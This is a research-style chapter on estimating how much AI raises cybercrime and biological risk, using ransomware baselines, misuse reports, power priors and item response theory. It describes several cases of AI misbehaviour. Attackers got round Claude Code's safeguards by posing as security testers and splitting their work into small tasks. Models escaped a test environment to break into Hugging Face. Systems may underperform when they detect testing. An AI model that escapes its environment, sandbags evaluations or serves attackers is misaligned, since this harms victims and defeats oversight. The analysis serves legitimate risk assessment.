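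Analysts can avoid predicting total harm by working backwards from a level of harm that would justify action. *Global Cybercrime Damages* (Lukosiute, Halstead and Righetti, 2026) describes how much AI would have to increase cybercrime to cause an extra $1 billion or $10 billion in damage. Evaluators could then ask whether a measured uplift is close to the required increase. But the required percentage increase depends on existing losses. An extra $10 billion is a 10% rise if cybercrime costs $100 billion a year, but a 1% rise if it costs $1 trillion. GovAI's *Estimating Global Yearly Cybercrime Damage Costs* warns that current estimates vary widely.

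## Records of real misuse as baseline and check

Analysts use records of real attacks from years when attackers had little useful AI to set a risk model's baseline, and records from later years to check its predictions. Both uses depend on crime figures that are incomplete and often inconsistent.

### How one baseline was built

Murray and colleagues published their full baseline for the scenario in which criminals hold small companies to ransom. The criminals work in groups of about ten and rent their ransomware from a supplier. They encrypt the victim's data and threaten to publish a stolen copy, a tactic known as double extortion.

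To estimate the number of these groups, the researchers assumed that eight leading suppliers had about 700 customers, partly because one supplier, LockBit, had 193 at its peak. They judged that about 200 of these customers were groups of the right size and skill. They assumed that 40% of those groups attack companies of the chosen size, 40% of those use double extortion, and 29% of those break in through a software vulnerability. That leaves about ten groups, with a range of 1 to 40.

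They estimated attempts per group in three ways: a limit of about 150 a year based on the hours each attack takes, 350 based on past successes, and 400 based on the income a group would need to stay together. They chose 200. Each attempt involves nine uncertain steps and has a 6.4% chance of success. A success costs the victim about $815,000, including $650,000 for recovery. Multiplying the factors gives losses of roughly $102 million a year.

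The number of groups is the most uncertain figure in this baseline, accounting for about half of the total uncertainty by the squared-logarithm method applied earlier to Righetti's model. Murray and colleagues used a different measure across all nine of their scenarios and found that the four factors contributed about equally to the uncertainty.

They also compared the result with an outside figure. Under their assumptions, each group collects $2.1 million in ransoms a year. If everyone in the ransomware business earned as much per person, ransoms worldwide would total about $600 million. Chainalysis, a company that traces cryptocurrency payments, put the total for 2024 at $813 million. The match is encouraging, but the comparison does not test recovery costs, which make up four-fifths of the estimated harm.

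### Failed attacks, silent victims and different definitions

The police, security companies and journalists behind these figures can count only the attacks they learn about. Murray and colleagues point out that attackers publish very little, and mostly about their successes. Victims may keep quiet to protect their reputation, and they cannot report attacks they never noticed. Insurers know what each claim cost, but only for companies that bought cover.

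Because failed attacks are mostly invisible, the researchers estimated the number of attempts from the number of successes. They took three to four successes per person per year and assumed that one attempt in ten succeeds, which gives 350 attempts a year for a group of ten. Assuming one in 20 would have given 700 attempts and the same number of successes. Records of successes can therefore support an estimate of baseline harm without showing how often attacks fail. The failure rate still matters for uplift, because AI could at most double a 50% chance of success but could raise a 5% chance up to twentyfold.

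Even the number of successes depends on whether a "customer" is a person or a group. LockBit's customers averaged about three victims a year, so a group of ten would have about 30 if each customer was one person, but about three if each customer was a whole group. The chosen values, 200 attempts with a 6.4% chance of success, imply about 13.

Published counts of attempts are even less consistent. One source reported 493 million ransomware attempts in 2022. Murray and colleagues assume that about 3,000 people carry out such attacks, which would mean about 450 attempts per person per day. The source probably counted every phishing email or automated scan, whereas in the risk model, an attempt means trying to exploit a known weakness at a particular company. The table shows similar problems with other quantities.

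| Quantity | Figures from different sources | Value in the baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks that use double extortion | 30% to 41%; sources that count any data theft give 83% to 96% | 40% |
| Victims who pay | 30%; 56% in a survey that may cover only each victim's worst attack | 30% |
| Average ransom paid | $0.55 million to $3.9 million | $0.55 million |

Using the highest average ransom in the table would raise damage per success from $815,000 to about $1.8 million. The figures also change quickly. In surveys by the security company Sophos, the average recovery cost across companies of all sizes rose by about half between 2023 and 2024, then fell by almost half in 2025. An analyst who compared 2025 with a 2024 baseline could attribute that drop to AI.

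Data on individual steps are scarcer still. Murray and colleagues estimated a 50% chance (range 20% to 90%) that attackers succeed in running their own software on the victim's machines, after considering how many companies use monitoring tools and how well small firms staff them. This is a reasoned guess informed by statistics, and a controlled trial without AI could improve it more than another year of crime reports would.

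### An espionage campaign run largely by AI

Records of attacks that involved AI could show how far attackers have moved from the baseline. The most detailed account is Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025). In September 2025, the company detected what it describes as a Chinese state-sponsored group using its coding tool Claude Code to target about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies.

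The attackers told the model that they worked for legitimate security firms and were testing defences. They also split the attack into small tasks that looked harmless on their own. The table shows how they divided the work.

| Step | What the AI did | What people did |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing targets | Very little | Chose the organisations |
| Reconnaissance | Mapped several targets' systems in parallel | Gave general direction |
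| Breaking in | Found weaknesses and prepared attacks | Approved the move to a live attack |
| Spreading through the network | Collected and tested login details | Approved their use |
| Taking data | Searched the data and sorted them by value | Approved what to take |
| Keeping records | Documented the whole operation | Nothing |

Anthropic estimates that the AI did 80% to 90% of the tactical work. In one example, the AI worked for one to four hours and a person for two to ten minutes. At that ratio, one operator could in principle supervise about two dozen intrusions at once. For a risk model, this most clearly suggests that AI could raise the number of attempts per actor. The simulated experts in SaferAI's study expected little change in that number, but the limits they cited may apply less to a state-backed group.

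The success rate is much less clear. Anthropic confirmed "a handful" of successful intrusions. If that means three to five, the attackers succeeded against 10% to 17% of their targets. This range is unsuitable for a risk model because Anthropic banned the accounts while the campaign was under way, and some of the other attacks might have succeeded later. The figures also cannot show uplift, because nobody has published how often the same group succeeds without AI.

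The model often overstated its findings and sometimes invented data. For example, it reported login details that did not work and presented public information as important discoveries. The attackers had to check its results, which Anthropic regards as an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks. Anthropic does not give an error rate, so an analyst cannot calculate how much of the time saved went into checking.

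Outsiders have little means of verifying the account because Anthropic does not name the victims or publish technical traces that other investigators could look for in their own networks. It inferred the 80–90% figure from the pace, volume and pattern of requests in its own records. The figure also measures how much of the work was automated, not how difficult that work was. If the attack depended on a few human decisions, 90% automation would not mean that a less skilled group could do the same.

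### What developers see, and what they choose to report

Three months before the espionage case, Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2025) described a large extortion operation that used Claude Code. It also described a criminal with only basic coding skills who sold AI-generated ransomware. In the hacking cases Anthropic reported that summer, people still directed the attacks closely.

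A larger set of cases covers 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026. In *Anthropic's first year of AI Threat Intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model* (2026), the law firm Mishcon de Reya reports that these users sought help at every stage of an attack, from reconnaissance to the final damage, and that 67.3% of them used AI to write malware. Anthropic concludes that the most dangerous users now stand out more for how they organise AI systems to work together than for their technical skill.

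Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. According to the security news site CyberScoop, they included Russian-aligned espionage against more than 20 organisations, break-ins linked to the criminal group ShinyHunters, and a group of Chinese undergraduates who produced software exploits. CyberScoop also reports that the company concluded AI has removed the skill advantage state hackers once had over lone criminals. If that is right, a risk model with separate step probabilities for each level of attacker should bring those probabilities closer together and include more actors able to attempt difficult attacks.

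The cases are weak evidence of how far to move either figure. WDBO, an American radio station, quotes Anthropic's warning that they "aren't typical misuse" but the most notable and novel activity the company has found. Unusual cases can prove that something is possible, such as a person with basic skills selling working ransomware, but they can't show how many people with basic skills tried and gave up.

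The 832 accounts include only users whom Anthropic caught, so even they are not a random sample. Suppose equal numbers of criminals use AI to write malware and to write phishing emails, and a developer detects and bans half of the malware writers but only a fifth of the phishers. Malware writers would then make up 71% of the banned accounts, although they are only half of the criminals. If the developer later improved its detection of phishing, its next report would show a shift towards phishing even if the criminals had not changed what they did.

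Developers also see only activity on their own systems. Someone who runs an open-weight model on a private machine leaves no record with any developer, and may have chosen it for that reason. The reports are therefore most useful for deciding which steps and kinds of attacker a risk model should include and choosing what to test. To estimate rates, analysts would need developers to publish how many accounts they examined, how they detected the banned ones, and how many attacks succeeded.

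### When a test reaches a real company

The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's models, described earlier, is evidence that benchmark skills can transfer to attacks on a real company, even though no criminal was using the models.

A success rate can't be calculated from this case alone, because the number of comparable runs is unknown. One break-in in ten runs would mean a rate of 10%, while one in 10,000 would mean 0.01%. The case also made news because the break-in succeeded, and failed attempts to reach an outside system would attract less attention. A developer can count the attempts by searching its logs for every run in which a model tried to leave the test environment, whereas nobody has complete logs of criminals' failures.

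Even a complete count would describe developers' systems rather than criminals. One of the models had not been released, so no criminal could have used it. The models were pursuing a benchmark score and did not have to demand a ransom, launder money or avoid arrest. A criminal might also pick an easier target than a technology company. In a ransomware risk model, the incident can inform estimates for breaking in and perhaps for moving through the network, but estimates for the later steps and the number of attempts need other evidence.

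### Registering predictions before a trial

SaferAI has proposed two ways to check its risk models against reality. The first is to register predictions of AI's effect before cyber uplift studies are run. Murray and colleagues expect this to be the least noisy test, but note that it is not always obvious how to turn a prediction about real attacks into one about a trial. They distinguish this from comparing two sets of estimates, such as those of human and simulated experts, because both sets could be wrong.

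A trial avoids many of the problems with crime statistics. The researchers know how many people tried, define success beforehand, and hold the AI system and the defences fixed. Registering a prediction in advance stops a modeller from adjusting it, or choosing which outcome counts, after seeing the result. To be useful, a registered prediction should name the participants, the AI system, the task and the time limit, and give a range as well as a best guess.

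Even a modest trial can distinguish between competing predictions. Suppose one model predicts that 60% of people with AI will complete a step and another predicts 45%. If 45 of 100 participants succeed, that result is nearly 100 times more likely under the second prediction than under the first. The laboratory trial of mid-2025 models, for example, showed that forecasts of the AI group's success had been much too high.

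A successful prediction would support only the part of the model that the trial covers. It would not test the model's estimates of the number of actors or the damage.

### Looking for AI in ransomware figures

The second proposal would test more of the model. Murray and colleagues say one of their models predicts a substantial rise in double-extortion attacks per group once AI saturates BountyBench. They expect companies that track cybercrime to notice the rise.

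The prediction must be quantified before anyone can test it. For attacks on small companies, the study's simulated experts estimated that the most likely number of attempts per group would rise from 200 a year at baseline to about 215 with the AI of late 2025 and about 250 at saturation, an increase of only 25% over baseline. They expected the number of groups to grow faster, from 10 to about 18, so total attempts would more than double. The human experts often gave higher estimates for such quantities, and the model based on their estimates may predict a larger rise per group.

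A 25% rise would be hard to detect. One count of active ransomware suppliers grew by 40% between 2023 and 2024, from 68 to 95, after police broke up LockBit. The next table uses invented numbers to show how other changes could hide the effect of AI or be mistaken for it.

| What happens | Groups | Attempts per group | Chance of success | Share reported | Reported attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
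| Starting point | 100 | 200 | 5% | 40% | 400 |
| AI speeds up attackers | 100 | 250 | 5% | 40% | 500 |
| The same, but police close 20 groups | 80 | 250 | 5% | 40% | 400 |
| The same, but defences improve | 100 | 250 | 4% | 40% | 400 |
| AI has no effect, but reporting improves | 100 | 200 | 5% | 50% | 500 |

Whether ransomware losses rise or stay flat in 2026 would therefore not show whether the prediction is right. Total losses are an especially poor test, because they also depend on ransom sizes and recovery costs. The simulated experts' 90% range for annual harm in this scenario runs from $9 million to $1.7 billion with the AI of late 2025 and from $30 million to $2.9 billion at saturation, so a measured loss of $200 million would fit either.

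The timing is uncertain too. Without published BountyBench scores for 2026 systems, analysts cannot tell whether the condition for the prediction has been met. Criminals may also gain access months after the first system reaches the required level, when an open-weight model catches up or someone defeats a closed model's safeguards. Murray and colleagues therefore advise analysts to record what the best closed and open models can do at each date.

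They identify the speed of change as the main difficulty. AI abilities and crime figures move together, so it is hard to attribute a change in crime to one level of ability. When Anthropic announced the espionage case, it said its evaluations had shown cyber abilities doubling in six months. At that rate, annual crime statistics would average over two doublings.

Criminals also change their methods for reasons unrelated to AI. According to Murray and colleagues, the Cl0p group was known for double extortion but increasingly only steals data. If other groups do the same, double extortion could decline even as AI makes every group faster. Counting all extortion attacks would avoid this problem but would no longer test the original prediction.

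Organisations that see attacks in progress could provide better data. Murray and colleagues suggest that large companies such as Google, Microsoft and Amazon, which face many attacks, could notice a change in the number or success rate of attempts at a single step. These companies see failures as well as successes and can apply the same definition every year. They could also compare steps where the model predicts a large effect with steps where it predicts almost none. If both kinds of step show the same rise, the cause is probably something other than AI, such as better detection. The comparison would still miss small companies, which are the victims in this scenario and have weaker defences.

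### Why biological attacks are too rare for this check

Biological attacks pose the opposite problem: there are almost no events to count, so the record sets only an upper limit on their frequency. If *p* is the annual chance of an attack and the years are independent, the chance of *n* years without one is

(1 − p)^n

Thirty years without an attack of a given kind would rule out, at 95% confidence, an annual chance above about 10%. The period in which AI could have made a difference is much shorter. Three years without an attack would rule out only an annual chance above 63%, and no serious model predicts a chance that high.

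Righetti's model shows how little we can learn from such a record. It puts the annual chance of an epidemic caused by a lone attacker at about 0.16% without AI and 1.1% in his AI scenario. The chance of a decade without such an epidemic is then 98% or 90%, so observing one would barely help to distinguish the two figures. It would take more than 300 years without an epidemic to make the record 20 times more likely under the lower figure. An epidemic next year would be strong evidence for the higher one, but that evidence would come too late to help prevent it.

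The rarity does rule out some extreme models. If a model combined many capable people, frequent attempts and easy production into a 20% annual chance of an event before AI, 30 years without one would have had only about a 0.1% chance of occurring. At least one of those three estimates would have to be much lower, although the record does not show which. Righetti's baseline is about one-sixtieth of the 10% limit, so 30 years without an event neither support nor contradict it.

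Events that precede an attack are more common than attacks. WDBO reports that Anthropic has blocked attempts to use its models for research that could have led to biological weapons. Counts of such attempts could help estimate intent, one of the most uncertain factors in Righetti's model, if developers published how many users they investigated and how they judged those users' aims. Much legitimate research on diseases looks similar, so a raw count of blocked requests would mix attackers with scientists and curious users.

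## Combining measurements with judgement in one estimate

For many quantities in a risk model, an analyst has both an expert's estimate and a test result that disagrees with it. The analyst can combine the two with Bayesian updating, which starts from the expert's estimate and moves it towards the test result. The size of the move depends on how much evidence supports each.

### Updating one step

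In the invented scenario with a baseline harm of $10 million a year, criminals without AI complete the second step 40% of the time. Suppose experts believe AI raises this rate to 60%, with a 95% range of 30% to 86%. A beta distribution with parameters 6 and 4, written Beta(6, 4), has that mean and range. This distribution carries the same weight in the estimate as ten observed attempts, six of which succeeded.

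In a later trial, 12 of 40 people with AI complete the step. To update the belief, the analyst adds the successes to the first parameter and the failures to the second:

Beta(6 + 12, 4 + 28) = Beta(18, 32)

The new mean is 18/50, or 36%, with a 95% interval of 23% to 50%. Expected harm falls from the experts' $15 million to $9 million, which is less than the baseline.

The trial has more weight in the combined estimate because it has four times as many observations as the experts' belief is worth. If the experts had given the same best guess with a narrower range, 38% to 80%, their belief would have been worth 20 observations and the combined estimate would have been 40%. Overconfident experts can therefore outweigh a good trial. Experts also have to give their estimates before they see the trial's result, or the analyst will count that result twice.

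If the experts' belief were sound and the trial matched the real step exactly, there would be only about a 5% chance of 12 or fewer successes. So either the experts expected too much of AI or the trial was harder than the real step, but the 40 results cannot show which.

### Discounting a trial that may not transfer

An analyst who doubts that the trial matches real attacks can count each participant as less than one observation. Statisticians call this method a power prior. Ibrahim and Chen proposed it in 2000 for reusing data from earlier studies, and researchers have since applied it in clinical trials and toxicology. The analyst raises the likelihood of the data (how probable they are for each possible success rate) to a power *w* between 0 and 1:

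updated belief ∝ (likelihood of the trial data)^w × initial belief

A weight of 0 discards the trial and a weight of 1 counts it in full. For successes and failures, the calculation amounts to multiplying both counts by *w*:

Beta(6 + 12w, 4 + 28w)

At a quarter of its full weight, the trial contributes three successes and seven failures. The result is Beta(9, 11), with a mean of 45%, a 95% interval of 24% to 67%, and an expected harm of $11.25 million. The trial and the experts now count for ten observations each, so the estimate falls halfway between the trial's 30% and the experts' 60%.

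With a weight of one half, the estimate is 40%, the same as the baseline. A lower weight makes AI appear to raise the risk, and a higher one makes it appear to reduce the risk. The analyst now has to judge how well the test result transfers to reality, instead of judging the success rate at the step directly. This may be easier, because the analyst can compare tests with reality at other steps and reuse what they learn.

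The apparent fall in risk may only reflect a test that is harder than the real attacks behind the 40% baseline. A control group would help to check this. If 8 of 40 people without AI completed the same test, AI would have multiplied the success rate by 1.5. Applying that ratio to the real baseline gives 60%, which matches the experts' estimate. The ratio still holds if the test is harder than reality by the same proportion for both groups. But it is much less precise, with a 95% interval of roughly 0.7 to 3.3, so using it avoids a possible bias but widens the range of the estimate.

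### Estimating the weight from paired results

*A Study on the Power Parameter in Power Prior Bayesian Analysis* (2022) describes two usual ways to set the weight: expert opinion in advance, or a criterion that measures how far the data conflict with the prior. Reznik (2026), in *The Optimal Discounting Parameter of the Power Prior under Predictive Log-Loss*, derives a formula for the weight that best predicts new data. For a single probability, it is

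w = 1 / (1 + 2nD)

where *n* is the number of observations in the test and *D* is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between test and field, a measure of how badly one success rate predicts results generated by the other. For small gaps, *D* is roughly the squared gap divided by 2*p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is the success rate in the test. The table applies this approximation to the trial of 40 people.

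| Typical gap between test and field | Weight | Observations the trial is worth | Estimate for step 2 | Expected annual harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 40 | 36% | $9 million |
| 5 points | 0.68 | 27 | 38% | $9.5 million |
| 10 points | 0.34 | 14 | 43% | $10.7 million |
| 12.5 points | 0.25 | 10 | 45% | $11.25 million |
| 20 points | 0.12 | 5 | 50% | $12.6 million |

A weight of one quarter therefore suits an analyst who expects the test result to differ from the real success rate by about 12 percentage points. The estimate crosses the baseline when the gap is about 7 points.

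The formula also implies a limit on what a larger trial can add. With a typical gap of 12.5 points, 40 participants count as 10 observations, 400 count as about 13, and adding more would barely raise that number. Past a certain size, evaluators gain more by making the test resemble the attack than by recruiting more people.

Reznik calculates that using twice the best weight makes predictions only slightly worse, and concludes that an order-of-magnitude estimate of *D* is enough. That is less reassuring here than for prediction in general, because doubling the weight from a quarter to a half removes the whole apparent effect of AI. The derivation also assumes that the initial belief is weak and that field data will follow. An analyst with a strong expert belief and no field data should therefore treat the formula as a guide.

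To estimate the gap, researchers need steps for which they have both a test result and a field result. They could, for instance, have the same security professionals attempt a step on a simulated network and, with permission, at real companies. Suppose they do this for five steps, and success is 0, 5, 10, 15 and 20 points higher in the field than in the test. The typical gap (the square root of the average squared gap) is 12 points, which implies a weight of about a quarter.

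But these gaps are all in the same direction, and a power prior gives a test less weight without correcting its bias. The average gap is 10 points, so an analyst can first raise the trial's result from 30% to 40%. The typical error is then only 7 points, which justifies a weight of about a half. The combined estimate becomes 47%, or $11.7 million, which is close to the earlier figure but is based on 30 observations in total instead of 20.

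Small studies would make the gaps look larger than they are. Two groups of 40 people with the same true success rate of 30% typically differ by about 10 points by chance. A hierarchical model can separate these chance differences within each pair from real variation between test and field. According to *ANPP* (2024), Chen and Ibrahim worked out in 2006 how the variance in such a model corresponds to a weight for the power prior. A range, a laboratory trial and a benchmark could each have its own weight. *Posterior Quantification of Borrowing from Multiple Historical Control Data* (2026) describes a way to link such weights through a common distribution, so that a source with few pairs can draw on data from the others.

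Statisticians have also tried letting the data for a single step set the weight instead, by giving the weight its own probability distribution and updating it along with everything else. Shen and colleagues (2023), in *Optimal Priors for the Discounting Parameter of the Normalized Power Prior*, proved that as data accumulate, the estimated weight falls to zero if the two data sets differ at all, and does not reach one even when they agree fully. Reznik argues that the fall to zero is harmless, because a tiny share of a huge data set is still worth several observations, but that the failure to reach one wastes information. *From priors to performance* (2026) covers another option, which is to mix a prior based on past data with a vague one and let new data shift the balance between them. These methods all need field results for the step in question, which analysts rarely have for attackers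 with AI. Pairs from other steps are a more realistic source, as long as the new step resembles them.

Some tests also record a different kind of outcome than the risk model needs, such as a grade for a written plan instead of success or failure. A standard power prior cannot combine the two kinds of outcome. *The scale transformed power prior for use with historical data* (2021) proposes a version that first converts between the two scales, though the analyst then has to justify the conversion as well as the weight.

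### Several indicators for one step

An analyst may also have several benchmark scores relevant to the same step. SaferAI's researchers used only one benchmark per factor, because experts would otherwise have to judge every combination of scores. With a second benchmark, each expert would have had to make 250 estimates for the ransomware scenario instead of 50, and with four benchmarks, 6,250. Many of the combinations would also be unlikely in a real system, such as solving the hardest tasks in one benchmark but only the easiest in a similar one.

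Murray and colleagues propose to replace the combinations with a latent variable, a quantity that nobody observes directly but that explains the scores. Item response theory, which psychologists developed for tests of people, does this with an ability *θ* for each system and two numbers for each task:

probability of solving the task = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

Here *b* is the task's difficulty, and a system whose ability equals *b* solves the task half the time. The discrimination *a* describes how sharply the chance of success rises around that point.

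Tasks that better separate the abilities in question have more influence in the model. Suppose a system's ability is equally likely to be 1 or 2, and experts estimate that its chance of success at the second attack step is 50% if its ability is 1 and 60% if it is 2. Before any test, the estimated chance of success at that step is 55%.

| Task | Solved at ability 1 | Solved at ability 2 | Estimate for step 2 after the system solves it |
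|---|---|---|---|
| Easy (b = 0, a = 1) | 73% | 88% | 55.5% |
| Hard (b = 2, a = 2) | 12% | 50% | 58% |

Solving the easy task hardly changes the estimate, because both systems usually solve it. A saturated benchmark adds almost nothing for the same reason. When a harder benchmark replaces it, analysts can place the new tasks on the existing scale by testing some systems on both benchmarks. Experts then only have to judge how the chance of success at each attack step depends on ability, which takes five questions per factor regardless of the number of benchmarks. A trial with one system also stays useful after that system is obsolete, because it fixes one point on the curve that links ability to success.

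An ability score has no meaning outside the statistical model that produced it. *Position: AI Evaluations Should be Grounded on a Theory of Capability* (2025) distinguishes ability from average accuracy and warns that people can misread results if evaluators don't say which one they mean. Experts cannot judge what a system with "an ability of 2" would do for a criminal group, but they can consider lists of the tasks such a system usually solves and usually fails.

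Researchers have begun to fit these models to large sets of evaluation data. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (2026) uses answers from up to 192 language models on eight safety benchmarks, with complete results for 169 of the models. It estimates the difficulty and discrimination of each item and looks for abilities that the benchmarks share. The approach is therefore workable at scale, but it is still far from a cyber risk model. The researchers collected one answer of at most 1,024 tokens per question, whereas AISI allowed up to 100 million tokens for a single simulated attack.

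A single ability may also be too few to explain a model's scores. GPT-6 Astra did much worse on Irregular's evasion tasks than on its network attacks, which suggests that attacking and hiding are partly separate skills. Fitting one ability to both sets of scores would probably overestimate its skill at evasion. *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"* (2026) tests this on HarmBench, the set of openly criminal requests mentioned earlier, by fitting statistical models with one ability and with several, including one with seven to match the benchmark's seven subject areas. The paper also checks for items on which two groups of AI models perform differently even at the same estimated ability. In a cyber benchmark, a leaked solution could cause such a difference, although the check would not reveal the cause.

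Each added ability requires more data and more questions for the experts. With two abilities at five levels each, the analyst again has 25 combinations to estimate. Adding a second ability makes sense only where the scores clearly separate and the attack depends on both abilities.

### Quantities that move together

Good estimates for each step can still give a poor total if the same factor affects more than one step. Suppose an analyst is unsure how much an AI system helps criminals. If it helps a little, criminals complete the second step 40% of the time and the third 15%. If it helps a lot, the figures are 80% and 35%. If both cases are equally likely, the averages are 60% and 25%, as in the earlier example with AI.

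| How the simulation draws the two steps | Possible annual harm, all values equally likely | Mean |
|---|---|---|
| Separately | $6 million, $12 million, $14 million, $28 million | $15 million |
| Together | $6 million, $28 million | $17 million |

Drawing the steps separately understates the mean and makes the worst case look half as likely as it is. Analysts can prevent this by adding the shared cause to the model as a quantity that both steps depend on. If they can't identify the cause, they can use a copula, a function that makes two quantities rise and fall together without changing the distribution of either. Murray and colleagues describe both methods but left them out of their cyber models for simplicity. Their models still capture part of the dependence, because benchmark results affect the estimates for several steps at once. Evaluators can address much of the rest by following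 the same people or the same AI runs through several steps. They then observe how often all the steps succeed, without having to assume how the steps are related.

Tests are much less useful for estimating how attackers and defenders will respond. In the earlier example, 20 extra groups attracted by AI raised expected harm to $18 million. If companies then improve their defences and cut success at the third step from 25% to 20%, expected harm falls to $14.4 million. If ten of the new groups also give up because attacks pay less, it falls to $13.2 million. Even a perfect trial of the second step would not detect either response. A cyber range with active defenders can show how well a security team stops an intrusion under way, but only records from real companies and criminals can show how many groups join or how much firms spend the following year.

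The order of events also affects the estimate. Murray and colleagues left defenders' responses out of their first models partly because they expect attackers to adopt AI sooner. If attackers do, harm could stay near $18 million for some time before it fell, and an analyst who modelled only the final state would miss the peak.

A weakness in testing could affect every estimate at once, for example if a system performs worse when it detects a test. Suppose an analyst uses test results to estimate an expected harm of $15 million for each of nine scenarios. Each estimate has a one in five chance of being too low because the tests missed some abilities, in which case the figure should be $36 million. The expected total is about $173 million whether the errors are independent or shared. But the chance that all nine estimates are too low is about one in two million if the errors are independent,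 and one in five if they have the same cause. If all nine are too low, the total is $324 million, more than twice the $135 million implied by the tests.

Murray and colleagues expect the probability of this kind of failure to outweigh every other parameter once analysts include it in their models. More tests of the same kind would not reduce it, because they would share the weakness. Evaluators can reduce it by giving systems larger budgets and better tools, or by having a separate team try to bring out more ability. Item response models may also help. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* compares systems' answers with the pattern expected from their abilities, to detect those that behave differently during evaluation. A system that solved hard tasks but failed many easier ones would deserve a closer look. One that consistently held back would look less able, so analysts still have to judge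 how likely it is that some ability remains hidden.

### Choosing what to measure next

Sensitivity analysis shows how much each uncertain quantity affects the result. The analyst varies one quantity at a time across its plausible range, or compares the spread of the result before and after fixing that quantity. Murray and colleagues recommend this analysis for finding the parameter that contributes most to the upper end of the risk. They also suggest looking for the expert disagreement that most affects the total.

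A measurement is useful only if it could change what someone does, so the quantity with the largest effect is not always the one most worth measuring. In decision theory, the value of information is the expected gain from choosing after learning something instead of before.

Suppose a regulator can require safeguards that cost $2 million a year and remove all the uplift in the example. For simplicity, the 45% estimate for the second step reflects a three in four chance that AI adds nothing and the true figure is 40%, and a one in four chance that the true figure is 60%. Uplift is then either zero or $5 million, with a mean of $1.25 million. Without more information, the regulator should not require the safeguards, since they cost more than the harm they are expected to prevent.

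If a perfect test revealed the true figure, the regulator would require safeguards only when that figure was 60%. The average cost would be a quarter of $2 million, or $500,000, instead of $1.25 million in expected harm, so the test would be worth $750,000 a year. The table compares this with the value of learning other quantities, each of which has two equally likely values.

| Quantity learned | Possible values | Expected annual harm | Value of learning it |
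|---|---|---|---|
| Success at step 2 | 40% or 60% | $10 million or $15 million | $750,000 |
| Success at step 3 | 15% or 35% | $6.75 million or $15.75 million | $0 |
| Number of groups | 50 or 150 | $5.6 million or $16.9 million | $0 |

The number of groups has the largest effect on total harm, but learning it would not change this decision. Even with 150 groups, the expected uplift would be $1.9 million, which is less than the cost of the safeguards. Learning the number would matter if the regulator had to enforce a limit of $16 million on total expected harm, because it could push the estimate over that limit, which new information about the second step alone could not do.

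Real tests are imperfect. If a test of the second step indicated the correct figure 80% of the time, it would be worth $300,000 a year. At 70% accuracy it would be worth $75,000, and at two-thirds or below it would be worth nothing, because even a result indicating 60% would not justify the safeguards. Raising the accuracy from 70% to 80%, perhaps by making a cyber range more like a real company, would make the test four times as valuable.
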